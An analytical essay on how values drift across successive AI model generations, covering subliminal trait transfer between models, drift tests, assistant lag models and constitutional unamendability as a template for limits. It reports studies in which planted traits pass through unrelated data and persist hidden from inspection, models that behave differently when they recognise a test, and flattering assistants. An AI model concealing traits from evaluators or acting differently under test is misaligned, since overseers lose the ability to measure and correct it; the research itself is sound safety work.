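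The challenge is fair, but the evidence from anthropology is weaker than it looks. Every culture that anthropologists have studied consists of people who get hungry, feel pain and were once children. The variety of these cultures shows how much values can differ among human minds, but we can learn little from it about other kinds of mind. For the same reason, an upbringing that works on children may not work on AI. Another commenter on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* points out that most children turn out reasonably well partly because of how their brains learn.

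Besides biology, past generations had the protection of being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part in them. A king who cared nothing for his subjects still needed farmers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, decision-makers will be under pressure to use fewer people, and institutions will lose much of their reason to look after them. A 20-point fall in concern for human welfare would therefore be more dangerous in AIs that didn't need us than in grandchildren who did, even though the amount of drift would be the same.

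Hanson would rely on law instead of shared values. He says people who move abroad should care less about whether the locals share their values than about whether the country has stable laws that protect property. Aaronson replies that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s should have looked at the culture as well as the laws, since the two change together. Hanson himself says people could hope to retire on their investments as more capable minds take over, but that this is far from assured if culture changes a hundred times faster than it does now.

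### One generation deciding for all the others

Hanson also makes a moral argument for the rule. He points out that parents teach their young children, but each generation is free to change its culture once it grows up. He thinks denying digital minds this freedom looks a lot like slavery.

C. S. Lewis raised a similar worry about humans in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in a later essay. Lewis imagines an age that learns to use eugenics and scientific education to shape its descendants however it likes. Later people may have wonderful machines, but the earlier age has already decided how they will use them. They live under "the dead hand of the great planners and conditioners". Even within the dominant age, only a few hundred people would hold this power.

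All parents influence their children. C. S. Lewis distinguishes traditional teachers from "conditioners", who would design the values of later generations. Traditional teachers believed in a moral law that bound them as much as their pupils, and Lewis compares them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners believe in no such law, so he compares them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

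Carlsmith replies that shaping future values need not be tyranny, even if there is no objective moral law. Suppose you can create either Alice, who only wants paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. You choose Bob, knowing he will use a powerful machine to create joy. Bob is as free as anyone else, because he makes his own choices for his own reasons. It would be different if Alice already existed and you altered her brain against her will.

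This defence is weaker for AI as developers build it now, because training repeatedly adjusts a system that already exists. If that system comes to have values it wants to keep, and if it is the kind of being that people can wrong, further training might be closer to brainwashing Alice than to creating Bob. Carlsmith thinks it matters what those values are. If the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children were to shoot him with a dart containing a drug that made him permanently kind, doing so would be permissible. Using the dart on a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her backyard would be much harder to justify.

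The human-parity rule lets later minds choose their own values, but the people who adopted it would still be making a decision for everyone after them, so the worry about conditioners still seems to apply. Carlsmith says that stepping back would leave future values to chance, natural selection and whoever else was still trying to influence them. Hanson expects the cultures of digital minds to dominate the world quickly. If they did, human children not yet born would live in a world shaped by minds that today's adults had chosen to set free. Being fair to AI successors may therefore mean being less fair to human ones, and the rule gives no way to weigh the two.

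### Applying the four tests

The reason for the human-parity rule is that we should treat all our descendants alike. This reason is only as strong as the claim that AIs are like descendants in the ways that matter.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe how human values would have changed without AI, and estimating this will get harder as chatbots influence more people. Researchers could use surveys from before chatbots became common, but they would still have to choose a country and a timescale. Depending on those choices, two people with the same data could reach answers that differ by a factor of 60.

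The rule also doesn't limit total change, so whether it works over many generations depends on which clock is used. At the invented rates, and if the direction stayed constant, support for free speech would take 500 years to cross the scale under the calendar, ten years under the generation clock and just over eight under the doubling clock. Hanson wouldn't consider this a fault, because he thinks our descendants should be free to become very strange. But anyone who wants to prevent eventual loss would have to add a separate cap.

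The most damaging test of the rule is to apply it to history. Every change in human values before AI existed was one that humans made without it, so the rule allows the spread of Nazi ideology as readily as the abolition of slavery. If an AI system's values moved towards Nazism no faster than young Germans' values did in the 1930s, its developer could cite those Germans as a precedent.

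## Measuring drift in AI models and the harm of preventing it

Applying the human-parity rule, or any other limit on how much AI values may change, would require measuring how much they change from one model to the next. Researchers have begun to do this with small models that anyone can download. They have also traced how a model passes a trait to its successor, sometimes through data that seems unrelated to the trait. But a limit can also be too tight, and a mathematical model from Google DeepMind shows how assistants that keep their users' old values could leave those users behind.

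### How values pass from one model to the next

The most visible route is a published document, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or the Model Spec that OpenAI has published since 2024. Both set out objectives, prohibitions, ways to settle conflicts between them, and character traits such as honesty and care. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution weighs rules against judgement. Rules make a model easier to predict and check, but judgement can adapt to situations the rules didn't anticipate.

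The balance between rules and judgement in a training document probably affects drift. Two successive models trained on the same flat rule should behave much alike, but where the document calls for judgement, they may apply the same words differently, as two judges do with one statute. The models' values in practice can therefore change even if the document doesn't. When a developer revises the document, at least part of the change is deliberate, and anyone can read the revision.

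Earlier models also produce some of the training data for later ones. Developers use them to generate text, and pages scraped from the web contain more and more of their output. The neutral answers about immigration that Bhatia and colleagues traced to old GPT-3.5 conversations probably spread in this way. In distillation, a new model trains on an older model's answers. In some other methods, an older model scores the new model's attempts, and training favours the ones that score highly.

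Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether models trained on another model's answers also pick up its opinions. They used survey questions to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, as "teachers", so that some sided with most Democrats and others with most Republicans. They made similar pairs for groups that differ in education or religion. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from a set of language puzzles, general knowledge or school mathematics, and three smaller "student" models trained on the answers. In every combination, students ended up closer to their own teacher's side than students of the opposing teacher did. This happened even with the mathematics questions, whose answers have no obvious partisan content. The comparison is between students of opposing teachers, so it doesn't show how far either moved from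 its original views.

Training can also exaggerate a majority. When 70% of the opinions in the training data came from one side, models that answered directly generally took that side more than 70% of the time. Models that reasoned first stayed closer to the proportions in the data. If each release exaggerated the majority again, a modest majority view could become unanimous within a few generations, but Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the process on the models' own output.

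### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one AI model can pick up another's traits by training on its output, even when that output never mentions them. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They also found that computer code and written reasoning could transmit traits.

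This seems to happen partly because the teacher and student usually start as copies of the same model. Training the teacher to prefer cats slightly changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and this also affects which digits it produces. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to produce the same digits tends to change in the same direction, and so acquires the preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for small training steps. Their attempts to pass traits between unrelated models mostly failed.

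Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that open a conversation. When students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves were trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, up to 50% of their answers mentioned wolves, compared with 9% for the original model. When the same students were tested without a system prompt, the figure was about 13%.

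Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning when they trained the whole of Pythia-160M, a very small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data or architecture. They counted a student as a success only if it preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a control group.

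| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among the successful |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for cats, dogs or tigers. The two results needn't conflict, because an effect this small that appears in a minority of runs is easy to miss. The risk seems greatest when a model trains on text from a close relative, such as an earlier version built on the same base.

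An AI model can also acquire traits from the scores it receives in training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge with a planted trait scored a student model's attempts at unrelated texts. The researchers ran 48 versions of the experiment and established in only some of them that the student acquired the trait. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait. Even a developer who filters all the training text could miss a trait passed on through scores.

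### What survives ten generations

Most of this research stops after one step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten steps in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences, had it write its own, and repeated the process for each new generation. They asked every generation 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each.

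The share of answers that mentioned an owl fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. Applying the formula for human retention rates to the first generation's 55.6% would leave only 0.3% after ten generations, but each generation after the first kept about 90% of the previous one's share on average. These figures describe three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly everything and the trait died out.

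A trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. But on all 20 questions, its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. When they added this difference to the original model's activity at the strongest setting, that model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, also without the system prompt. An inspector who tested these models only without a system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

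Over many generations of models, traits seem to fade more often than they grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief and trained each later model on its predecessor's output. When the models learned by imitating this output, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. They grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, and the growth disappeared when each cycle began with a fresh copy. So the exaggerated majorities that Liu and colleagues found after one round needn't keep growing in later rounds.

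A fresh start helps because it returns each generation to the same base model. It helps less when the developer also replaces the base model, since the new one will have learned from a web full of text written by older models.

### Comparing successive models

Two commercial releases differ in far more than one planted preference. *The Moving Target* audited open chat models and found an average change of 8 points per release. Its results show why the size of each change can be misleading. The table gives some of the audit's scores for three successive generations, where higher is better.

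| Model line and test | First | Second | Third | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, avoiding social bias | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 | −17.8 |
| Yi, recognising toxic text | 47.3 | 56.8 | 69.8 | +22.5 |
| Mistral, truthfulness | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 | −0.8 |

Qwen's score on social bias rose 24 points and then fell 22. A cap of 15 points per release would have ruled out both changes, while a 15-point cap on total change from the first generation would have allowed the third, which scored almost the same as the first. Yi's score rose 9.5 points and then 13, so the per-release cap would have allowed both changes. The cap on total change would have ruled out the result, even though it was an improvement.

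A cap on the average can also miss a narrowing in the spread of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) plots the answers of successive Qwen models on Schwartz's ten values. Earlier and smaller models gave scattered answers that partly overlapped with those of humans, while the answers of later and larger models formed tight clusters. This suggests a narrowing, but the newer models were often also larger, so we can't tell how much of it came from size. Plotting ten values in two dimensions also distorts the distances between answers.

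Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how easily their views can be changed. Liu and colleagues compared Democratic-leaning models that had leaned Republican after their first round of training with others that had leaned Democratic throughout. When they scaled down the changes from the last round, 59% of the first group's Democratic answers became Republican, compared with 1% of the second group's. A developer who had just corrected a model's values might therefore see a perfect score even though the correction could easily be undone.

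In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) criticizes most studies of drift for giving one figure with no margin of error. If a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, readers can't tell whether the model changed or whether the same model would have scored 0.9% on another day. Kaplan proposes calibrating the test like a laboratory scale. Researchers would first compare two samples of answers from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. They would then deliberately cause a known amount of drift and check that the test detects it.

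To cause the drift, Kaplan trained two models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, and the other was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason first. Kaplan then tested, among other things, whether each model would take chances to expand its own resources and whether it would accept being stopped. Llama's answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Qwen's looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. But when Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, its answers also got steadily worse as the share rose. The training had changed Qwen even at lower shares, but reasoning had kept the change out of its answers.

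This matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A successor could pass a test with reasoning on and then behave differently for customers who have turned it off. This difference also makes "the model's values" harder to define. One could say that Qwen's values had drifted, or that they hadn't as long as it could reason first. A limit would have to specify the reasoning setting, and the cautious choice is to test with reasoning both on and off. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes comparisons between releases less reliable. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment for this reason.

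### Stable individuals in a distorted society

Even an accurate test of each model could miss a change in a whole population. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, researchers had three AI models play about 1,200 people from eight cultural regions. The people's backgrounds were taken from real respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers assigned each simulated person a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (putting security first) to self-expression. Each then had about six conversations with others on topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. An AI judge rated the values each expressed in the first two conversations, and then the values expressed across all of them.

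| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted after the first two conversations | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Expressed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Traditional and survival-minded at the end (10.3% as assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Moderate on both scales at the end (19.8% as assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The first two rows use the stricter of two scoring rules, which counts someone assigned to one side as having left it if they come across as balanced. By this measure hardly anyone drifted, yet the society ended up far from the one the researchers had designed. With Gemma, the traditional and survival-minded group nearly quadrupled and the moderates shrank by two-thirds.

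The two findings are compatible because they have different starting points. Drift is the change since the first two conversations, while distortion is the distance from the assigned values. Most of the simulated people never expressed their assigned values, so the distortion was already present in those first conversations, and measuring change from that point shows stability.

A limit on individual drift needs a starting point from before the successor was built. If a company introduces a new model in January and tracks its values from February, it may report a drift of 2% even if the model never resembled its predecessor. The limit also needs a check on the population as a whole, because changes that each stay within the limit may cancel out or all go in the same direction.

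The exact percentages may be off, since another AI model did the judging. When the researchers dropped the personal backgrounds and gave GPT-4o only the assigned values, the share of simulated people who expressed those values at the start rose from 44% to 71%. Drift also rose, from 1.9% to 3.7%, but the 3.7% was only three people in a smaller group of 82.

### When values change too little

A model that never changed would pass any cap on drift. To explore the harm such a model could do, Tomašev and colleagues wrote equations describing a person who uses a personal AI assistant while the world changes. *V* is the person's values, *M* is the assistant's picture of those values, and *E*, the environment, is the values that would serve the person best in present conditions.

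Suppose a farmer has always put a large harvest first, and the climate is getting drier. *E* moves towards saving water, and the farmer's values follow as the wells run low. The assistant learns of the new priorities only after the farmer has adopted them. In the meantime it gives advice based on the old ones, which pulls the farmer back. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the equations are

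change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

Here *w* is how quickly the person learns from circumstances, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards that picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it describes the assistant's influence rather than how good its values are.

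Now let the environment move at a constant speed *v*. After a while the person and the assistant move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then becomes v = λ × (V − M), so the assistant trails the person by v/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives v = −αv/λ + w × (E − V), and rearranging it gives the person's lag:

E − V = v × (1 + α/λ) / w

The paper derives the same result as *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*). When *v* is 0.01 and *w* and λ are both 0.1, the lags are as follows.

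| Assistant's influence (α) | Person behind environment | Assistant behind person | Assistant behind environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

An assistant with an influence of 0.5 leaves the farmer's values six times as far behind current conditions as an assistant with no influence would. The farmer lives by values that suited conditions 60 steps ago instead of 10.

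The third column may be more worrying, because the assistant's picture of the farmer's values differs from the actual values by 0.1 in every row. Someone comparing the two could conclude that even the most influential assistant is serving the farmer well. The agreement is real, but the assistant has produced part of it by slowing the change in the farmer's values.

Faster updating reduces the lag. If λ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the lag at an influence of 0.5 falls from 0.6 to 0.2. It can't fall below 0.1, which is the lag of a person with no assistant.

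### Sudden changes and slower societies

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants, this time with social influence and random changes. They described values on 60 scales, 40 shared by everyone and 20 that mattered only within a local group. People with more influential assistants ended up worse off when the environment drifted. They also took longer to recover when it jumped, especially if α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1.

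In one simulation with an extreme jump, people whose assistants had little influence on them recovered quickly, while people whose assistants had a strong influence were still badly adapted at the end. The second group also kept using their assistants because, by assumption, people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, whether or not its advice works. Flattery makes it harder for them to stop relying on the assistant because it hides how outdated the assistant's picture is.

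In the simple equations, with *w* and λ still at 0.1, a person closes half the gap after a sudden jump in about 7 steps with no influence from the assistant, and in about 38 steps when α is 0.5. The person eventually closes the rest of the gap if the environment doesn't change again, so in this model an assistant causes a long delay but not a permanent lock-in.

The outlook is worse if people shape their environment, as they do when laws and institutions follow public opinion. In another version of the model, institutions move towards the average person's values at a rate κ, and the whole society's speed of change becomes

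v / [1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ)]

If κ is 0.1 and the other values stay the same, society moves at half its outside speed when α is zero and at one-seventh of that speed when α is 0.5. People trail their environment by only 0.05 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The gap is small because the environment has slowed too, so a survey that measured the gap between people's values and those of their institutions would miss most of the stagnation.

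The developer's own values can also move groups away from the values they need. Suppose two groups need opposite values, +1 and −1, and every assistant also follows a fixed constitution at 0. If α is 0.5, and the constitution influences the assistant as strongly as the user does, the groups settle at about +0.29 and −0.29, even if their members never meet. So even a constitution that is a sensible compromise can leave both groups with values that suit neither.

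### How far to trust the model

The equations almost guarantee that the assistant does harm, because *E* is by definition the right place to be and the assistant can only pull people towards their own past. Real assistants can also push people forward. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone with such an assistant might adapt faster than someone without one.

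The environment can also change in a terrible direction. In Germany in the 1930s, the values that made life easiest moved towards Nazism, and an assistant that held people to their earlier values might have done some good. Tomašev and colleagues say that their model can't distinguish harmful drift from useful adaptation, and that attachment to older values may protect people when human rights are under attack. Their proposed remedy is an assistant that holds users less firmly to their earlier values when they fall behind the changing environment, which would make this protection weakest during such attacks.

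The model also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out the replacement of older people by younger ones, which is one of the main ways a society escapes old values. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider it a reasonable approximation only within a single generation. It gives a good reason to worry about assistants that update slowly, but a regulator can't use its numbers to decide how much drift to require.

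### Feedback loops and values that last

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, argues that training creates a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from text those users helped produce. Each round could entrench beliefs that were already common, including false ones. Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and with records of conversations with GPT models. In the records, diversity dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage different uses, so the records are suggestive rather than conclusive.

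Models that learn from one another could strengthen the loop. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two people who have no contact, but whose assistants train on each other's output. When the assistants learned much faster from each other than from their users, they grew alike, and a lasting gap opened between each assistant and its user. Inheritance between models can therefore move them away from the people they are supposed to follow, even though it looks like continuity to the developer.

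The processes described so far slow change by accident. Someone might also slow it on purpose, and digital storage makes this much easier than it was for any past society. A religious order that wants to preserve its founder's values has to pass them on through people who forget, misread and disagree. A computer can keep several copies of each bit (a single 0 or 1) and regularly correct any copy that differs from the majority.

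A rough calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose each stored bit has a chance *p* of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on a given day. Keep five copies of every bit and reset them to the majority once a day. An error then survives only if at least three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

10 × p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. A petabyte, which is far more than all the books in any library, contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and a billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. Multiplying the three numbers gives a one in 10,000 chance of a single wrong bit in a billion years. Storing the whole set at five separate sites would also protect it against fires and earthquakes.

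Storing a perfect copy of some values doesn't ensure that a system will act on them. An AI system has to keep learning facts and methods, and if its values are spread through the rest of its thinking, as ours seem to be, new experience may alter them. Its owners could regularly restore an old version, or keep a copy of the original and consult it on new cases. They would need the power to stop anyone from interfering, perhaps for a very long time. No one has built such a system, and developers can't yet reliably give an AI the values they want, let alone preserve them.

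Even then, a mistake in reasoning could change what the values mean in practice. For example, a civilisation might permanently commit itself to making people happy. One of its AI systems then finds an argument that a new drug produces twice as much happiness as anything else, but the argument contains an error that all the other systems share. The civilisation gives everyone the drug, which leaves them feeling nothing, even though the stored statement of its values hasn't changed. To rule this out, the civilisation would have to forbid any line of thought that might change how it understands happiness, which would also prevent it from discovering any mistake in its original understanding.

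## Writing a limit and testing it on a worked example

Suppose a company scores its AI assistant from 0 to 100 for honesty, according to how often it tells users unwelcome truths. The company replaces the model every six months for six years, making 12 replacements. A limit could restrict how far the score moves at each replacement or in total, or it could require each new model's score to move part of the way back towards the original.

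### Per-step, cumulative and anchored limits

A per-step limit compares each version only with its predecessor. If the cap is 3 points and each of 12 successive versions scores the full 3 points lower than the last, an assistant that started at 90 ends at 54, a drop of 36 points, without ever breaking the rule. Chain continuity can likewise survive a complete change of values.

If the steps are random instead, they partly cancel out. With a standard deviation of 3, the typical distance from the start after 12 steps is 3 × √12, or about 10 points. But roughly a third of the steps would exceed 3 points, so a company would want a looser cap. A cap of 6 would block only about one step in 20, but it would also allow a steady drift of 72 points. Noisier training makes it harder to set a per-step cap that allows harmless versions and still stops a steady drift.

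A cumulative limit caps how far any version may move from the first. With a cap of 15 points, the steadily drifting lineage reaches the limit at version 5, and version 6 would exceed it. Among lineages with random steps, about one in five would exceed the cap within 12 replacements. The rule allows a jump of 15 points in a single release, so it may need a per-step cap as well. It also lets early versions use up the change allowed to later ones, so in the steadily drifting lineage, the team that builds version 6 can't move any further from the original, however good its reasons.

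An anchored limit pulls each version back towards a fixed reference. The company might, for example, mix the original model's answers into every new round of training. Suppose 80% of the existing deviation carries forward each time:

new distance = 0.8 × old distance + new step

With random steps, the spread *s* stops growing when the pull cancels the new variation, at s² = 0.64 × s² + 9. That gives s = 3 / 0.6 = 5 points, half the spread of the lineage with no anchor. If every step is 3 points in the same direction, the distance reaches 14 points at version 12 and settles at 15, where the 20% pull offsets the 3-point push. Doubling the push would double the settling point to 30, so an anchor without a cap does not guarantee a limit on total change.

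### When the reference is wrong

These limits all assume that the original score is worth protecting. Suppose instead that the company is tracking concern for animals, the first version scores 40, and careful reflection would support a score of 70. Each new version could improve by 3 points.

| Limit | 12 steps of 3 points in one direction | 12 random steps | Reference wrong by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
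| Per-step, 3 points | 36 points | About 10 points (needs a looser cap) | Corrected after 10 versions |
| Cumulative, 15 points | Stops at 15 points | Never more than 15 points | Stuck halfway |
| Anchored, 80% carried forward | 14 points, settling at 15 | About 5 points | Settles halfway |

The per-step limit delays the correction by five years but doesn't prevent it. Under the cumulative limit, the score stops at 55. The anchored lineage also ends up near 55, and holding it at 70 would take a push of 6 points in every version. If nobody notices the mistake, nobody pushes, and the anchored lineage stays close to 40. The limit that best controls random drift therefore also does the most to preserve the founders' errors. A fixed reference never catches up with users, whereas the assistants in Google DeepMind's lag model eventually do.

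### Noticing small steps and replacing the reference

A steady drift can be hard to see because even an unchanged model scores differently from one test to the next. Engineers detect such drift with a method called CUSUM, which ignores deviations up to a set allowance, adds up the excess over successive observations, and raises an alert when the sum passes a threshold that chance is unlikely to reach. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies it to simulated data on how differently a model treats two groups. For the honesty score, the company could ignore the first point of every step and raise an alert when the rest adds up to more than 10. Steady steps of 3 points would add 2 each time and trigger the alert at version 6.

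The company may also have good reason to replace a reference that is out of date or mistaken. The danger is that each new reference resets the count to zero. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to keep counting. Lonkar is concerned with AI agents that modify their own prompts, memory and tools, and wants to stop a series of apparent improvements from wearing away abilities they used to have. Each update must stay within a tolerance of a fixed reference. Anyone who wants a new reference has to compare it with the old one in a "bridge test", which has a tolerance of its own. The largest possible fall from the original reference is then

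total fall allowed = current tolerance + sum of all bridge tolerances

Suppose every tolerance is 3 points. If the company never replaces the reference, the score can fall by 3 points in total. If it replaces the reference twice, the score can fall by 9. If every version becomes the reference for the next, there have been 11 bridge tests by version 12, and the score can fall by 36. So the formula gives a cumulative limit if the company never replaces the reference, a per-step limit if it replaces the reference with every version, and something in between if it replaces the reference less often.

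The sum is valid only if every comparison uses the same test and the same kinds of questions. Lonkar also limits only falls, which makes sense for abilities, since getting better at arithmetic isn't a loss. For values, the cap has to limit both rises and falls, because a rise in obedience could be as much of a loss as a fall in honesty.

Even a well-designed limit fails if the evaluator is biased. Lonkar simulated updates that lowered a model's true score by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an evaluator that overrated every update by 0.25, so the harmful ones looked like improvements. A procedure that relied on this evaluator approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates. A procedure that first checked the evaluator against a more careful one approved no harmful updates, but it needed a lot of data. With 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 for checking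 the evaluator, this second procedure approved only 66% of the good updates. With 20,000 of each, it approved them all. Lonkar hasn't tried the method on a real agent.

### Protecting a core

A cap on the amount of change doesn't account for which values are changing. People might welcome a 20-point change in an assistant's sense of humour and be alarmed by a 5-point fall in its honesty. The alternative is to protect a few central values and let the rest change, much as many constitutions make some provisions unamendable. According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, 17% of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 did this, compared with 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013.

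Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is the best-known example. In the Constitute Project's translation, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, Article 79 allows an amendment if it wins a two-thirds majority in each of the two legislative chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. But Article 79(3) rules out any amendment, whatever its majority, that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

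India's constitution has no such clause, but its Supreme Court found an implied limit in *Kesavananda Bharati* in 1973. By seven votes to six, the judges held that Parliament may amend any article but not alter the constitution's "basic structure". Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti* stresses that the court spoke of damaging or destroying this structure and avoided the word "change". On that reading, the doctrine protects an institution's purpose more than its present form. Parliament could replace the parliamentary system with a presidential one, or replace judicial review in some situations with an equally independent procedure.

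A right can also fall outside the core. The Indian constitution originally listed property among its fundamental rights. Justice Khanna, whose vote decided *Kesavananda*, held that property was not part of the basic structure, and in 1978 Parliament turned it into an ordinary legal right.

### How courts decide what belongs to the core

Article 79(3) of the Basic Law gives German judges a written list of protected principles, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) describes as exhaustive, but they still have to interpret it. Parliament had amended the Basic Law so that parties working to abolish democracy could lose their state funding, and the court had to decide whether this damaged the principle of democracy. Democracy normally requires the state to give parties equal opportunities. The court held that this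 requirement protects only parties that respect democratic principles themselves, so the amendment did not damage the protected principle.

In an earlier case, the judges agreed about the core but disagreed about whether an amendment had touched it. The amendment allowed the police to bug the homes of people suspected of particularly serious crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) held that human dignity gives absolute protection to the most private conversations. Six of the eight judges upheld the amendment by reading it together with the rest of the constitution, so that it did not permit recording such conversations, but struck down parts of the law implementing it. The other two thought the amendment itself was void because its wording lacked this protection. They argued that Article 79(3) has to prevent any "gradual chipping away at the cornerstones of our Constitution", which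 it can't do if judges uphold each amendment by interpreting it generously.

The dissenters were describing the forced march version of the sorites paradox, in which each step is a small exception to human dignity rather than a new model. Protecting a core of values therefore doesn't remove the paradox.

India has had a clear case of such a slide. In 1951 Parliament created a list of laws, the Ninth Schedule, that nobody could challenge for violating fundamental rights. It began with 13 land-reform laws. By 2007, when the Supreme Court of India decided *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu*, it had 284 entries, many of them unrelated to land. The nine judges remarked that the schedule was "no longer a mere exception". They allowed challenges to every law added since the *Kesavananda* judgment and set out two questions about each one. Does the law violate a fundamental right?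 If so, does the violation damage or destroy the basic structure? The second question depends on the law's actual effect, so judges have to answer it case by case.

Courts can also stop legislators from abolishing the limit. In 1976 the Indian Parliament passed an amendment declaring that its power to amend the constitution was unlimited and that no court could question its amendments. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1980, reasoning that a body with limited power can't use that power to remove the limits. A limit on value drift needs similar protection, since a lineage that had drifted far enough might otherwise vote to remove it.

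### What critics say about judges choosing the core

The main objection is that unelected judges have the final say on what a country stands for. In 2023 India's vice president questioned whether Parliament's power to amend the constitution could depend on another institution, and called the basic structure doctrine a wrong tradition. *Understanding Judicialization Of Mega Politics* criticizes the court for never settling what the basic structure was, which left the question to its own discretion. According to The Wire, the legal scholar Upendra Baxi said that working out what the court had decided in *Kesavananda* was as delicate as explaining the Mona Lisa's smile. Each judge in the majority gave a different list of features, according to Verfassungsblog, and the court has since added others, such as judicial review and the independence of the judiciary.

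Judges may also have interests of their own. In 2015 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have reduced judges' control over judicial appointments. The ruling may have protected the courts from a powerful government, but it also protected the judges' own power, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more to the judges.

Defenders of the doctrine reply that giving Parliament unlimited power to amend the constitution would be worse. In 1975, while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was appealing against a ruling that had cancelled her election, Parliament amended the constitution so that courts could not review the election. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike that down too. In Governance Now's *The Constitution cannot be altered* (2026), the retired judge Abhay Oka says that *Kesavananda* "has saved democracy in India". The 1975 case strongly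 supports the defenders, because almost any plausible list of what a democracy must keep would include elections that a court can check.

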